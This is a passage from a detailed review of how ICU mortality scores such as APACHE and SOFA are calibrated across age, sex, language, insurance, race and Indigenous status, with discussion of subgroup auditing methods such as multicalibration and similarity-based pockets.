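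This doesn't show that APACHE III is miscalibrated. Secombe and colleagues removed its age points, adjusted for age separately, and added socioeconomic status, which the score doesn't include. The crude figures show no obvious error in either direction, although median risks are a poor substitute for total predicted deaths. The researchers list as a limitation that the severity scores were calibrated on broad datasets and not for Indigenous people. The 876 hospital deaths among Indigenous patients are enough to estimate their SMR to within about 7%, so the same registry could largely settle whether APACHE III is miscalibrated for them.

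The result also depends on who counts as Indigenous. The ICU registry and the death register often recorded a patient's Indigenous status differently. When the researchers counted patients as Indigenous if either source recorded them that way, the adjusted odds ratio for death within 12 months rose from 1.24 to 1.55. The higher figure is probably an overestimate, because the death register includes only people who have died. Using it to reclassify patients adds deaths to the Indigenous group but no survivors.

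*Incidence and outcomes of critical illness in Indigenous peoples* (Bowker, Williams and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies, 12 from Australia or New Zealand and three from Canada. Indigenous patients were 1.14 times as likely as non-Indigenous patients to die in the ICU (interval 0.98 to 1.34), though results varied widely between studies. Severity scores were generally similar between the groups. But in one New Zealand study of 52,552 patients, Māori patients averaged higher APACHE III scores than European patients (50.6 versus 46.0) despite being 13 years younger. The review pooled death rates, not SMRs, so it can't show whether the scores predicted those deaths correctly.

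### West Africa

Developers built the main severity scores using data from patients in high-income countries, and ICUs in West Africa generally don't use them because nobody has validated them there. *Validation of intensive care unit predictive scoring systems in West Africans* (Hayfron-Benjamin, Quartey-Papafio and colleagues, 2026) describes a study to test APACHE IV, SAPS 3, SOFA and several other scores at two large referral hospitals in Ghana. The researchers believe it will be the first to validate all the major ICU scores in a sub-Saharan African population. The hospitals' ICUs treat more than 400 patients a year, and the study will use records from 2017 to 2026. The team plans to compare observed with predicted deaths, calculate AUROCs and develop an equation for local use.

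The study will show whether the scores work in these Ghanaian hospitals, but it won't isolate the effect of ethnicity. All the participants will be Ghanaian, and their hospitals differ from the American hospitals used to develop APACHE IV in equipment, staffing and how early patients arrive. Any of these differences could raise or lower the SMR even if the score had no ethnic bias.

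## What audits found by age, sex, language and insurance

SOFA and SOFA-2 make larger errors by age than any of the scores above make by race. They predict too many deaths among young adults and too few among old people. Errors by sex are small and vary by score. The findings on language conflict.

Most of the evidence comes from two American audits. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Prognostic Bias of Critical Illness Severity Scores*, tested how SOFA and APACHE IVa predicted death in hospital across 196,310 patient encounters from eICU and MIMIC. Ellen and colleagues tested SOFA-2 on the first ICU stays of 64,015 patients treated between 2008 and 2022 at the Boston hospital that supplies MIMIC's data. Of these patients, 4,596 (7.2%) died in the ICU or within six hours of leaving it. Because the two audits overlap in hospital and years, their agreement is weaker evidence than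 it would be if they had used separate sets of patients.

### What the SMRs are measured against

SOFA has no equation for the risk of death, so Liu and colleagues compared each group with the overall cohort. Their SMR of 1.09 for women means that women died 9% more often than patients with the same SOFA scores in the whole cohort.

The 9% gap is measured against an average that includes women, so the gap between women and men is wider. An earlier version of the study, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022), covered 173,930 encounters in two databases and reported standardized mortality ratios (SMRs) of 1.05 to 1.11 for women and 0.92 to 0.97 for men. If the database with the higher SMR for women also had the lower one for men, as the averaging requires, women's SMR was 21% above men's in that database and 8% above in the other.

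APACHE IVa does have an equation, so its SMR could show whether predicted risks are too low in absolute terms. The 2022 version of the study reported that APACHE IVa predicted too few deaths at every age and in both sexes. That contradicts Sarkar and colleagues, who found that it predicted far too many in the same database. The abstract of the 2024 version drops the claim and reports only that APACHE IVa under-predicted for the oldest patients compared with the overall cohort. This narrower result and Sarkar and colleagues' finding could both be true. If the SMR were 0.75 for the whole cohort and 0.90 for the oldest patients, the equation would predict too many deaths in both groups, but by a smaller margin among the oldest.

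### Age

Ellen and colleagues fitted their regression to the whole cohort, so the intercepts below also compare each group with the average patient:

| Age | Patients | Median SOFA-2 | Died in ICU | AUROC | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–44 | 8,428 | 3 | 4.1% | 0.85 | −0.44 | 1.17 |
| 45–64 | 20,726 | 4 | 5.8% | 0.80 | −0.31 | 1.05 |
| 65–74 | 14,735 | 4 | 6.9% | 0.75 | −0.08 | 1.04 |
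| 75 and over | 20,126 | 5 | 10.1% | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.93 |

The youngest patients' odds of death were about a third lower than predicted, and the oldest patients' were nearly 50% higher. Together, the two intercepts imply that the oldest patients had about 2.3 times the youngest patients' odds of death at the same score. The gap was smaller among very sick patients. At a score of 10, 19.3% of the youngest group and 24.5% of the oldest died, an odds ratio of only 1.4. Most of the error must therefore be at low scores, where most patients are.

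The fall in AUROC is harder to explain. The scores of the middle half of patients span four points in every age group, so a narrower range of scores among older patients seems less likely to be the cause, though the extremes could still differ and they affect AUROC considerably. Ellen and colleagues suggest that chronic illness and reduced physical reserve affect survival in ways the score doesn't capture, though they note that adding a frailty rating to the original SOFA hardly improved it in earlier work. Decisions to withdraw life support are another possible cause.

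The 2022 version of Liu and colleagues' study found the same pattern with the original SOFA. The AUROC fell from 0.81 in the youngest patients to 0.67 in the oldest. The SMR was 0.55–0.60 at ages 16–44 and 1.54–1.57 at ages 80 and over.

The calibration error is expected because SOFA gives a 25-year-old and an 85-year-old the same points for the same blood pressure and kidney function. If the older patient is more likely to die, any single risk assigned to those points will be too high for the younger patient and too low for the older one.

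Hermsen and colleagues measured how much SOFA's omission of age matters among patients on life support, most of whom had COVID-19. In the St. Louis hospitals, patients under 40 had a higher average SOFA score than patients over 80 (6.25 against 5.30). The equation based on SOFA alone predicted almost the same risk of death for both groups, 13% and 14%, but 5% of the younger group and 31% of the older group died. In the Chicago hospitals, each decade of age multiplied the odds of death by 1.36 at a given SOFA score, the same effect as 2.6 more points. By that estimate, a 75-year-old with a score of 5 has about the same risk of death as a 35-year-old with a score of 15.

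Those figures probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary intensive care. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* found that age alone predicted mortality better than SOFA in hospital patients with COVID-19, but worse than SOFA in the general eICU population.

### Whether APACHE's age points help

The age points in APACHE III and IVa should correct most of the difference in average risk between young and old patients, but they do little to rank patients of similar age. Liu and colleagues' 2022 results fit this. APACHE IVa ranked both the youngest and the oldest patients better than SOFA did, but its AUROC fell from 0.88 in the youngest to 0.75 in the oldest. That drop of 0.13 was almost as large as SOFA's drop of 0.14.

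The age points don't fully correct calibration either, since the 2024 version still found relative under-prediction of deaths in the oldest patients. APACHE IVa is the better score for old people, but a unit that treats many of them could still look worse than it is when units are compared by standardized mortality ratio (SMR).

Severity scores used outside intensive care can also rank older patients poorly. *The most commonly used disease severity scores are inappropriate for risk stratification* examined five scores used for sepsis in emergency departments. Death rates rose steeply with the score in patients under 70 but hardly at all in patients over 70.

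### Sex

In Boston, SOFA-2 ranked patients by risk of death equally well among women and among men, with an AUROC of 0.77 for each. Liu and colleagues found that SOFA and APACHE IVa both ranked patients slightly less well among women. The calibration intercept for SOFA-2 was 0.12 for women and −0.09 for men, so women had about 23% higher odds of death than men with the same score. The difference disappeared at scores of 15 and above, where about 61% of each sex died.

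The age error may explain part of this gap. *Association of gender with outcomes in critically ill patients* (Mahmood, Eldeirawi and Wahidi, 2012) found that women were on average 2.5 years older than men across 261,255 American ICU admissions. If the same was true in Boston, and risk rose with age as steeply as Hermsen and colleagues estimated, this age difference would raise women's odds by about 8%, roughly a third of the gap.

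Studies that take age into account find much less difference. Hägglöf, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Age-related sex differences in intensive care treatment and outcomes*, used the Swedish national registry, which covers all 81 of the country's ICUs and 303,875 patients. The table gives women's odds of death divided by those of men with similar age and severity (95% intervals in brackets):

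| | Sweden, 2012–2024 | United States, 2004–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of severity | SAPS 3 | APACHE acute physiology score |
| Outcome | Death within 30 days | Death in the ICU |
| All ages | 1.03 (1.01–1.05) | 0.98 (0.95–1.02) |
| Younger patients | 0.93 (0.86–1.00), under 51 | 0.83 (0.76–0.91), under 50 |
| Older patients | 1.03 (1.01–1.05) | 1.02 (0.98–1.06) |

The American column is the closest evidence on APACHE III, because APACHE IV uses the same physiology points. An odds ratio of 1.03 is a very small difference. If 20% of men with a given score die, about 20.5% of comparable women do. Liu and colleagues likewise reported that SOFA significantly under-predicted risk for women, but APACHE IVa did not. However, neither registry study tested a published equation. Both fitted regressions to their own patients, which may have corrected some of the scores' errors.

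Errors in opposite directions also offset each other in the overall ratios. In Sweden, women's odds of death were 42% higher than men's after cardiac arrest and 16% higher with sepsis, but 18% lower with bacterial pneumonia. In the American data, women's odds were 80% higher after coronary bypass surgery and 32% lower in flare-ups of chronic lung disease. A unit that specialises in one of these conditions could have a substantial sex gap even if its country as a whole has none.

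The evidence on younger women is less consistent than it appears in the table. Samuelsson, Sjöberg and colleagues (2015) found no survival advantage for women below the age of menopause in four years of data from the same Swedish registry (*Gender differences in outcome and use of resources*). They found that older men survived cardiac arrest more often than older women. Hägglöf and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 21 studies with 505,138 patients, in which women had higher risk-adjusted mortality. The difference was no longer significant when studies at high risk of bias were excluded.

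For SOFA itself, the largest European study supports the Boston result less than its conclusion implies. *Sex differences in the SOFA score of ICU patients with sepsis* (Zimmermann, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) examined 5,078 patients from the Swiss national registry. Women averaged 7.5 points on admission and men 7.8, and the difference was concentrated in the kidney, liver and clotting components, which depend on blood tests. The study concludes that women's lower scores did not bring better short-term outcomes, and Ellen and colleagues cite this as similar to their own finding. But 13.8% of the women and 15.2% of the men died in the ICU. That difference is not statistically significant, but it is in the direction expected from the scores, and a gap of 0.3 points shouldn't change mortality by much. The Swiss data therefore give no sign that women die more often than men with the same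 score.

Even a real excess of deaths among women wouldn't prove that a score underestimates how ill they are. *Sex differences in limitations of life-sustaining treatment in the intensive care unit* (Hägglöf, Eriksson and colleagues, 2026) examined decisions to withhold or withdraw treatments such as ventilation and dialysis in 111,354 Swedish patients. Women had 21% higher odds of such a decision than men of the same age and SAPS 3 score, and the decision came earlier, at a median of 2.8 hours after admission for women and 4.5 for men. Some women may have died because they received less treatment. Or doctors may have noticed frailty that SAPS 3 misses, in which case the score would be too low. The registry data can't separate these explanations. In Switzerland, treatment limits were about equally common in both sexes.

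### Language

Both audits found that SOFA ranks patients less well if their primary language isn't English. Liu and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.726 for these patients in MIMIC, compared with 0.783 for English speakers. Ellen and colleagues reported 0.73 and 0.77 for SOFA-2. They had set 0.05 as the smallest difference likely to matter clinically, which is slightly less than Liu's gap of 0.057 and slightly more than their own gap of 0.04. Ellen and colleagues did not adjust for age, which could account for some of their gap if the non-English speakers were older.

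The audits' calibration results differ. Liu and colleagues found an SMR of 1.38 for non-English speakers, meaning that these patients died 38% more often than the overall cohort at the same SOFA score. Ellen and colleagues found an intercept of 0.00 (interval −0.11 to 0.10), so the odds of death were at most about 11% higher than predicted.

The choice of outcome could explain part of this. *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score* notes that ICU mortality excludes deaths after patients leave the unit. If non-English speakers more often died on an ordinary ward, Liu and colleagues would have counted those deaths and Ellen and colleagues mostly would not have.

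The make-up of the groups is another possible explanation. The 2022 version gave SMRs of 0.85 for English speakers and 1.4 for everyone else. If these two groups formed the whole reference cohort, non-English speakers would have to account for about 27% of expected deaths for the SMRs to average 1, but they were 9% of patients in Ellen and colleagues' data. The earlier group may have included people with no recorded language, or the reference cohort may have been wider than the two groups. In the later audit, 80 of the 347 patients with no recorded language died (23%), about three times the odds that SOFA-2 predicted. The evidence for worse ranking is reasonably good, but the SMR of 1.38 needs confirmation before anyone relies on it.

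### Insurance

Ellen and colleagues also compared patients by insurance. Medicare is the American public programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, and Medicaid is the one for people with low incomes.

| Insurance | Patients | Died in ICU | AUROC | Calibration intercept (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 18,073 | 4.7% | 0.81 | −0.42 (−0.49 to −0.35) |
| Medicaid | 9,149 | 6.1% | 0.82 | −0.23 (−0.32 to −0.14) |
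| Medicare | 33,789 | 8.5% | 0.73 | 0.16 (0.12 to 0.20) |
| Other | 3,004 | 10.7% | 0.78 | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.68) |

The Medicare result probably reflects the age error again, an explanation also given in the study. The comparison between Medicaid and private insurance is more interesting because neither mainly covers old people. Medicaid patients had about 21% higher odds of death than privately insured patients with the same SOFA-2 score (rough interval 8% to 35%). Age could still contribute, but poorer health before admission is at least as plausible an explanation. The "Other" group had the worst calibration, with odds 73% higher than predicted, but this result is hard to interpret because the group mixes unspecified kinds of cover.

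### Race, and the patients whose race nobody recorded

SOFA-2 did not show the over-prediction for Black patients that Sarkar and colleagues found with older scores.

| Recorded race or ethnicity | Patients | Died in ICU | AUROC | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 42,338 | 6.0% | 0.77 | −0.18 |
| Black | 5,833 | 6.0% | 0.79 | −0.10 |
| Hispanic | 2,285 | 5.4% | 0.76 | −0.26 |
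| Asian | 1,925 | 6.9% | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Other | 2,471 | 6.2% | 0.78 | −0.15 |
| Unknown | 9,163 | 14.1% | 0.74 | 0.65 |

At the same score, Black patients' odds of death were 1.08 times those of white patients (rough interval 0.96 to 1.22). No recorded group's AUROC differed significantly from that of white patients.

The regression included patients of unknown race, whose many deaths raised the predicted risks of all the other groups. The negative intercepts therefore don't mean that SOFA-2 over-predicts for nearly everyone with a recorded race. Without the unknown group, the regression would give white patients an intercept close to 0, since they would make up 77% of the cohort.

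Patients of unknown race were 14.3% of the cohort but 28% of the deaths. Their median SOFA-2 score was only one point higher than in the other groups, but their odds of death were almost twice what the score predicted. Ellen and colleagues suggest that some were too ill for staff to complete their records. Someone who arrives unconscious and dies the next day may never be able to state their race. The category also includes people who declined to answer, who may have little in common with the rest.

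An audit that drops patients of unknown race removes many of the deaths that the score failed to predict. In Boston, ICU mortality would fall from 7.2% to 6.0%, and the score would appear to perform more evenly than it does. Dropping them can also distort the comparison between races. Suppose that patients of unknown race had a 14.1% death rate whatever their race. If 5% of them were Black and the rest were split among the other races in the same proportions as patients whose race was recorded, the ratio of Black to white death rates across all patients would be 0.91. If 20% were Black, it would be 1.12. The ratio among patients whose race was recorded is 1.00, so dropping the others could hide a racial gap as large as the one in APACHE IVa, in either direction.

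## Searching for errors beyond the usual demographic groups

The audits above mostly sorted patients by one attribute at a time, such as race or sex. Such audits can miss errors confined to patients with a particular combination of attributes, such as older women or uninsured Black patients. They can also miss overestimates and underestimates of risk that cancel out in a group's average.

### How errors cancel

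Suppose a score gives each of 4,000 patients a 10% risk of death. Each of the four combinations of age group and sex contains 1,000 patients, so the score predicts 100 deaths in each.

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 70 deaths, SMR 0.70 | 130 deaths, SMR 1.30 | 200 deaths, SMR 1.00 |
| Older | 130 deaths, SMR 1.30 | 70 deaths, SMR 0.70 | 200 deaths, SMR 1.00 |
| All ages | 200 deaths, SMR 1.00 | 200 deaths, SMR 1.00 | 400 deaths, SMR 1.00 |

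Among the older women, 13% die, but auditing by sex and by age separately doesn't reveal this excess. Exactly 10% of each group die, whether the group is women, men, younger patients or older patients, so separate calibration curves don't reveal it either. The interval for the older women's SMR runs from 1.09 to 1.54, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Real errors rarely cancel out this neatly, but the sex differences for cardiac arrest and pneumonia nearly did in Hägglöf and colleagues' Swedish data.

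### Crossing race, sex and insurance

The obvious remedy is to audit combinations of demographic categories. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026) did this with 4,400 ICU stays in MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III from the same Boston hospital. Five ethnic categories, two genders and three types of insurance gave 30 groups. The study audited a neural network that predicts death. It did not test APACHE or SOFA, and it reported error rates at a 50% cutoff instead of calibration.

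The model flagged 80.5% of the Black patients who died. Among Black women who died, it flagged 94.4% of those with Medicare (17 of 18, 95% interval 74% to 99%) but only 40% of those whose insurance was neither Medicare nor Medicaid (2 of 5, 95% interval 12% to 77%). A direct test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.02. That would be fairly persuasive if the comparison had been chosen in advance, but this one stands out among dozens of possible comparisons. The study calls the lower estimate imprecise, and at least half of its 30 groups had five deaths or fewer.

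The evidence on false alarms is firmer. The model flagged 28% of survivors in the "Other" ethnic category. The share ranged from 21% to 37% across the four largest combinations within that category, each of which had 24 to 27 deaths. The two Medicare groups had the highest rates, and white patients showed the same pattern. But Medicare patients are mostly older, so their higher rates may simply reflect higher risks. Al Noman and colleagues show that averages by ethnicity hide real variation in error rates, but only checking calibration within the combinations could show whether the predictions were wrong.

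The study also compared ways of making the model fairer, and the choice of measure mattered as much as the choice of groups. Reweighting the training data nearly eliminated false alarms in every group and kept accuracy high. But it also cut the typical share of deaths that the model flagged from 70% or more to between 15% and 45%, depending on ethnicity.

### The price of many comparisons

Testing more groups produces more false alarms. If an auditor tests 30 groups of a perfectly calibrated score at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, if the tests are independent. A Bonferroni correction limits that chance to 5% by requiring a p-value below 0.05/30 in each test, but distinguishing an SMR of 0.75 from 1 then takes about 120 deaths instead of 47. Each additional attribute also divides the same deaths among more groups.

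A computer can search far more than 30 groups. With 50 yes-or-no facts about each patient, combinations of four facts define about 3.7 million groups. Correcting for that many tests raises the requirement to only about 390 deaths per group, so a large database can support a very wide search for errors in big groups. However, few small groups have 390 deaths, and checking millions of groups takes a lot of computation.

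### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed a standard for such searches. The auditor first chooses a collection of groups, which may overlap and need not involve race or sex. The collection might contain every group defined by a combination of four attributes, or every group that a small decision tree can pick out.

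A score is calibrated to within α in a group if, among members with the same predicted risk, the average true risk is within α of the prediction. The definition excludes up to a fraction α of the group, because very few people will have some of the predicted risks. The score is multicalibrated if it is calibrated to within α in every group in the collection.

The algorithm starts from an existing set of predictions and corrects them:

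1. Sort the predicted risks into narrow bands, such as 5–10% and 10–15%.
2. In every group and band with enough patients, compare the average predicted risk with the share who died.
3. If the two differ by more than α in some group and band, add the difference to the predicted risk of every patient there.
4. Repeat the checks with the new predictions, and stop when none of them fails.

The algorithm has to repeat its checks because the groups overlap. In the example above, with α set at two percentage points, women as a whole pass the check. Older women fail it, so the algorithm raises their predicted risk from 10% to 13%. The women still at 10% are now all younger, and only 7% of them died, so the group "women" now fails the check. The whole cohort needs four corrections.

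The process has to end because each correction brings the predictions closer to the true risks. If a group and band contain a share q of all patients, and their predictions are off by d on average, correcting them reduces the average squared distance between predicted and true risks, over all patients, by q × d². That average can't start above 1 or fall below 0, so if d is at least α for every correction, there can be at most 1/(qα²) corrections. If α is five percentage points and every corrected set contains at least 1% of patients, the limit is 40,000.

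By the same argument, multicalibration doesn't reduce accuracy. Each correction moves the predictions closer to the true risks on average, whereas equalizing error rates can move them further away. Multicalibration also helps with scores that are calibrated but fail to identify the sickest patients. If the collection includes a group defined by the measurement that the equation left out, the algorithm will separate the patients whom the equation grouped together.

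In practice, the algorithm works from recorded deaths instead of true risks, and it checks the same patients repeatedly. Each round's results determine what it checks next, so it can fit chance patterns. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this with a technique from privacy research that prevents the results from depending too heavily on any one patient.

Multicalibration's guarantee covers only groups that are in the collection and above a minimum size. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) points out that the method can overlook groups nobody thought to include. Multicalibration also can't correct a biased outcome measure. If a score predicts cost as a stand-in for illness, the algorithm will make it predict cost accurately for more groups.

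### How much data it needs

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) established that the number of patients required for multicalibration grows as 1/ε³, up to logarithmic factors, where ε is the permitted error. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many patients, compared with four times as many for ordinary calibration, where the number grows as 1/ε². By the same measure, the analysis of the original multicalibration algorithm gave 1/ε⁷, or 128 times as many. The number of groups matters much less, because the required number of patients depends only on its logarithm.

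The faster growth applies when the auditor adds groups as the permitted error, ε, shrinks. With a short, fixed list of groups, the number of patients needed still grows as 1/ε². The proof divides patients into cells by the groups they belong to and estimates the death rate in each cell. Ten overlapping groups can create 1,024 cells, so the audit may still need many patients.

These results protect small groups less than they seem to, because the paper weights each group's error by the group's share of all patients. A group with 1% of the patients can therefore never have a weighted error above 0.01, however bad the predictions for it are. An auditor who cares about such a group has to set ε well below 0.01 or use a definition that measures error relative to the group's size, as the 2017 paper does.

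*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) proves that measuring an existing score's multicalibration error can take more computation than learning a new multicalibrated score from scratch. This result concerns very large collections of groups. If there are only 30 groups, an auditor can check each one.

### Multicalibration on hospital data

Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, tested the method on models that predict whether an emergency patient will need a hospital bed. They used 160,016 visits by adults in Boston and 22,222 visits to a children's hospital. The table gives the average calibration error across combinations of race or ethnicity and gender, where 0.083 means predictions were off by about 8 percentage points:

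| Groups used in the correction | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.083 | 0.111 |
| Race or ethnicity and gender, separately | 0.074 | 0.086 |
| Combinations of the two | 0.065 | 0.080 |

Correcting for the combinations worked better than correcting for each attribute separately, and it left the AUROC almost unchanged. But the remaining errors were much larger than the algorithm's intended limit of one percentage point, probably partly because it considered sets as small as 0.1% of the training data, or about 80 adult visits. If the true share of patients needing a bed in such a set were 30%, the observed share would typically differ from it by about five percentage points by chance. Correcting a set that small to within one point mostly fits noise, which causes errors in new patients.

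Other researchers have used far more data per group. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, a review, describes a study that adjusted a heart disease score and a fracture score, each using data from over a million people. The study's groups were combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history, and each had to contain at least 5,000 people.

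Published death rates can also serve as the algorithm's targets when individual patients' outcomes aren't available. Early in the pandemic, *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model* used the algorithm to adjust predictions based on individual patient data to match Chinese death rates by age and sex. The developers had planned to include chronic diseases too, but dropped them because they doubted the quality of the published figures.

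### Growing a tree of subgroups

Auditors often want a short list of the groups with the worst errors rather than a corrected score. Neher and Wolfson produce such a list with a method they call an unfairness tree, which builds groups one split at a time.

At each step, the method sorts patients by each available variable, such as age, and compares the running share of all predicted deaths with the running share of all actual deaths. If patients up to age 75 account for 60% of predicted deaths but only 50% of actual deaths, the gap at that age is 10 percentage points. To see how large a gap could arise by chance, the method shuffles the pairs of predictions and outcomes among patients 500 times. If the strongest variable passes a Bonferroni-corrected test, the tree splits the patients where the gap is widest, then repeats the search on each side, up to five levels deep.

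The researchers tested the method on simulated data with ten variables, two of which defined groups with inaccurate predictions. With 1,000 patients and no real error, the tree split 4.8% of the time, close to the intended 5%. In the most severe case, predicted odds were 65% too high for patients in both groups and 11% or 22% too high for patients in only one. With the same number of patients, the tree then split 94% of the time and chose at least one of the two responsible variables 92% of the time. It identified the combination only 29% of the time, even though the method was designed to find intersections.

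Small errors were even harder to detect. When the odds were 13% too high for patients in both groups, the tree made a split in only 11% of the simulations. APACHE IVa's gap between Black and white patients is about that size. Detection improved with larger samples, but an auditor using this method would need far more than 1,000 patients to find a similar gap.

Neher and Wolfson then audited six models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, using 30,510 patients from a large trial in the early 1990s. Overall, the models had AUROCs of about 0.78 to 0.82 and were generally well calibrated. For one of the most detailed models, the tree identified a group that a standard audit by race, age or sex would not have examined. Deaths exceeded predictions among the 5,013 patients who had enrolled outside the United States, had waited more than an hour for relief of their chest pain, and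 had no previous cardiovascular disease.

The method compares shares of deaths, so it can't detect an error that is proportionally the same in every group, a limitation that matters for APACHE. If a score predicted a third too many deaths in every group, both running totals would still match and the tree would make no split. An auditor should therefore check the overall SMR first. The estimated errors in the final groups are also exploratory, because they come from the same data used to choose the groups. An auditor must check them in other patients, as Neher and Wolfson did with a fifth of the trial data.

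### Grouping patients by similarity

Modenesi and colleagues instead formed the groups without looking at the score's errors. They applied this method to APACHE IVa using records of 91,713 ICU stays at 147 hospitals.

The researchers first divided the hospitals at random into three sets: 59 to train a machine learning model for comparison, 44 to form the patient groups, and 44 for the audit. No hospital's deaths were therefore used both to form a group and to check for errors in it.

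To form the groups, the researchers trained a random forest, a collection of 200 decision trees that predict death from about 90 first-day variables. Each tree sorts patients into small sets called leaves. Two patients count as similar if many trees put them in the same leaf. The trees mostly split on variables that help predict death, so patients who differ only in something irrelevant still tend to end up together. A clustering algorithm then finds sets of similar patients, called pockets. The attribute by which the audit compares patients, such as race, is not used to form the pockets.

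In each pocket, the audit estimates the mean error (predicted minus observed death rate) to show where a score is wrong. It also estimates the gap between two demographic groups' mean errors to show whether the score is more wrong for one group than for another among broadly similar patients.

To allow for multiple testing, the researchers simulate how large the biggest apparent error across all the tests would be by chance, treating each hospital's patients as a unit. They report only errors larger than this. Unlike a Bonferroni correction, this method accounts for overlap between the tests.

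They also don't test a pocket if there are too few data. Each group in a comparison needs at least 100 patients, 10 predicted deaths and 10 predicted survivors. The patients must come from at least 15 hospitals, and no hospital may supply more than 20% of them. The rule uses predicted deaths instead of actual ones, so the results can't influence which pockets the researchers test.

Forming groups without using the score's errors can make some errors harder to locate. In 12 of 15 simulated scenarios with a small error planted in one kind of patient, the method located the error better than every alternative. In the other three, a grouping built from the model's errors did better, and in two of those the error depended on a variable unrelated to the outcome. An auditor who suspects that kind of error would do better with a method that looks for errors directly, such as Neher and Wolfson's tree.

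### Where APACHE IVa over-predicts

The audit of APACHE IVa covered 20,923 stays at 40 hospitals:

| Patients | Predicted deaths | Observed deaths | Error in percentage points (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11.0% | 8.1% | 2.9 (0.9 to 4.8) |
| Low-risk pocket, half of all stays | 5.4% | 2.4% | 3.0 (1.9 to 4.2) |
| Moderate-risk pocket | 5.7% | 5.4% | 0.2 (−1.7 to 2.2) |
| Pocket of mostly ventilated patients | 21.2% | 16.9% | 4.3 (0.03 to 8.5) |
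| Neurological pocket | Not tested | Not tested | One hospital supplied over 20% of stays |

The overall SMR of 0.74 agrees well with Sarkar and colleagues' results. The new finding is that the low-risk pocket, with an SMR of only 0.44, accounts for about half of the excess predicted deaths.

The low-risk and moderate-risk pockets had almost the same average predicted risk, but patients in the moderate-risk pocket died more than twice as often. A pooled calibration curve would mix the two. Most patients in the low-risk pocket had no blood gas test, which may help explain the difference. Doctors often skip that test when a patient looks well, but APACHE gives a missing result the same points as a normal one, so the equation can't account for the doctor's judgement. The comparison model, which was not trained on data from these hospitals, showed no detectable error in any of the three pockets.

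These pocket results are exploratory because the researchers had planned to test gaps between demographic groups and added the mean errors after reading the audit data. In their simulations, tests of mean errors produced false alarms about 9% of the time instead of 5% when patients in the same hospital had similar outcomes. Under a stricter threshold, the overall error and the error in the low-risk pocket remain significant, but the error among ventilated patients does not.

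### Racial gaps inside the pockets

The researchers planned the racial comparison in advance but had little data for it. Only two pockets, from a coarser grouping, had enough patients to compare Black and white patients, and neither showed a significant gap. This result is compatible with the gap that Sarkar and colleagues found, about one extra predicted death per hundred Black patients. For the comparison model, the audit could rule out gaps larger than five percentage points for nearly all Black patients, but it could easily miss a gap of one point.

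The Hispanic–white comparison was impossible because Hispanic patients were concentrated in too few hospitals. The data were equivalent to data from only about four equal-sized hospitals, and the rule required ten. Any difference between the groups could have come from those hospitals instead of from the score.

Keeping whole hospitals separate is part of the problem. In simulations based on the same patients, about 70% of those with a planted error fell into subgroups with too few patients to test. Splitting individual stays at random reduced this to 13%. But an audit with a random split would answer the easier question of whether the score works for future patients at hospitals already in the data, not at new ones.

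### Two ways for a racial gap to arise

Modenesi and colleagues also re-examined the care-management algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues had found to understate Black patients' needs. They used 48,784 synthetic records generated from the original data and converted the algorithm's score into a predicted number of chronic conditions.

The converted score predicted an average of 1.35 conditions, close to the 1.36 observed, but it was wrong in all five pockets. In the pocket of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier illnesses, which held about a third of the records, it predicted 0.78 too few conditions on average. In the four healthier pockets, it predicted 0.19 to 0.72 too many. A second grouping, based on the strongest individual predictors, isolated the sickest 3% of records. The score predicted an average of 4.3 conditions for these patients, who had an average of 7.7.

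Overall, the score understated Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than white patients'. The pockets separate two sources of this gap:

- **Concentration.** The high-blood-pressure pocket contained 49% of Black patients' records and 33% of white patients'. The score understated illness there for both groups, so the error affected a larger share of Black patients.
- **A gap between similar patients.** Within that pocket, the score still understated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than white patients'. Two other pockets also had significant gaps.

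The second source appears to be larger. The average error in the high-blood-pressure pocket was about 1.2 conditions lower than in the other pockets. If the two groups were spread similarly over those other pockets, the 16-point difference in concentration explains only about 0.2 of the 0.65.

Correcting the score for everyone in the pocket would remove the part of the gap that comes from concentration, but Black patients there would still have lower scores than equally ill white patients. Training the model to predict illness instead of cost largely fixed both problems. The resulting model had no significant error or racial gap in any pocket, though overall it still understated Black patients' conditions by 0.13 more than white patients'. All of these figures describe the synthetic records, which may not reproduce every pattern in the real ones.

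## Why a score mis-predicts for one group

Relative to APACHE IVa's predictions, Black patients in eICU died less often than white patients. A cause of this gap must raise predicted risk or lower recorded deaths more for Black patients than for white patients. This counts against some obvious explanations, such as oxygen sensors that miss low oxygen in darker skin, tests that nobody orders and poorer treatment. These would all tend to produce the opposite error, with more deaths among Black patients than the score predicted.

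Sarkar and colleagues doubted that the age of the equations was responsible, because old equations should affect every group equally. They thought it unlikely that Black and Hispanic patients had received better care, or that the same physiological state leads to a different course of disease in different ethnic groups. They mainly suggested that patients start from different baselines, so a Black patient may arrive with the same abnormal results as a white patient but have changed less from their usual state. They also mentioned obesity, younger age and development data in which about 70% of patients were white. Other studies make it possible to test much of this reasoning.

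### Ageing equations and new hospitals

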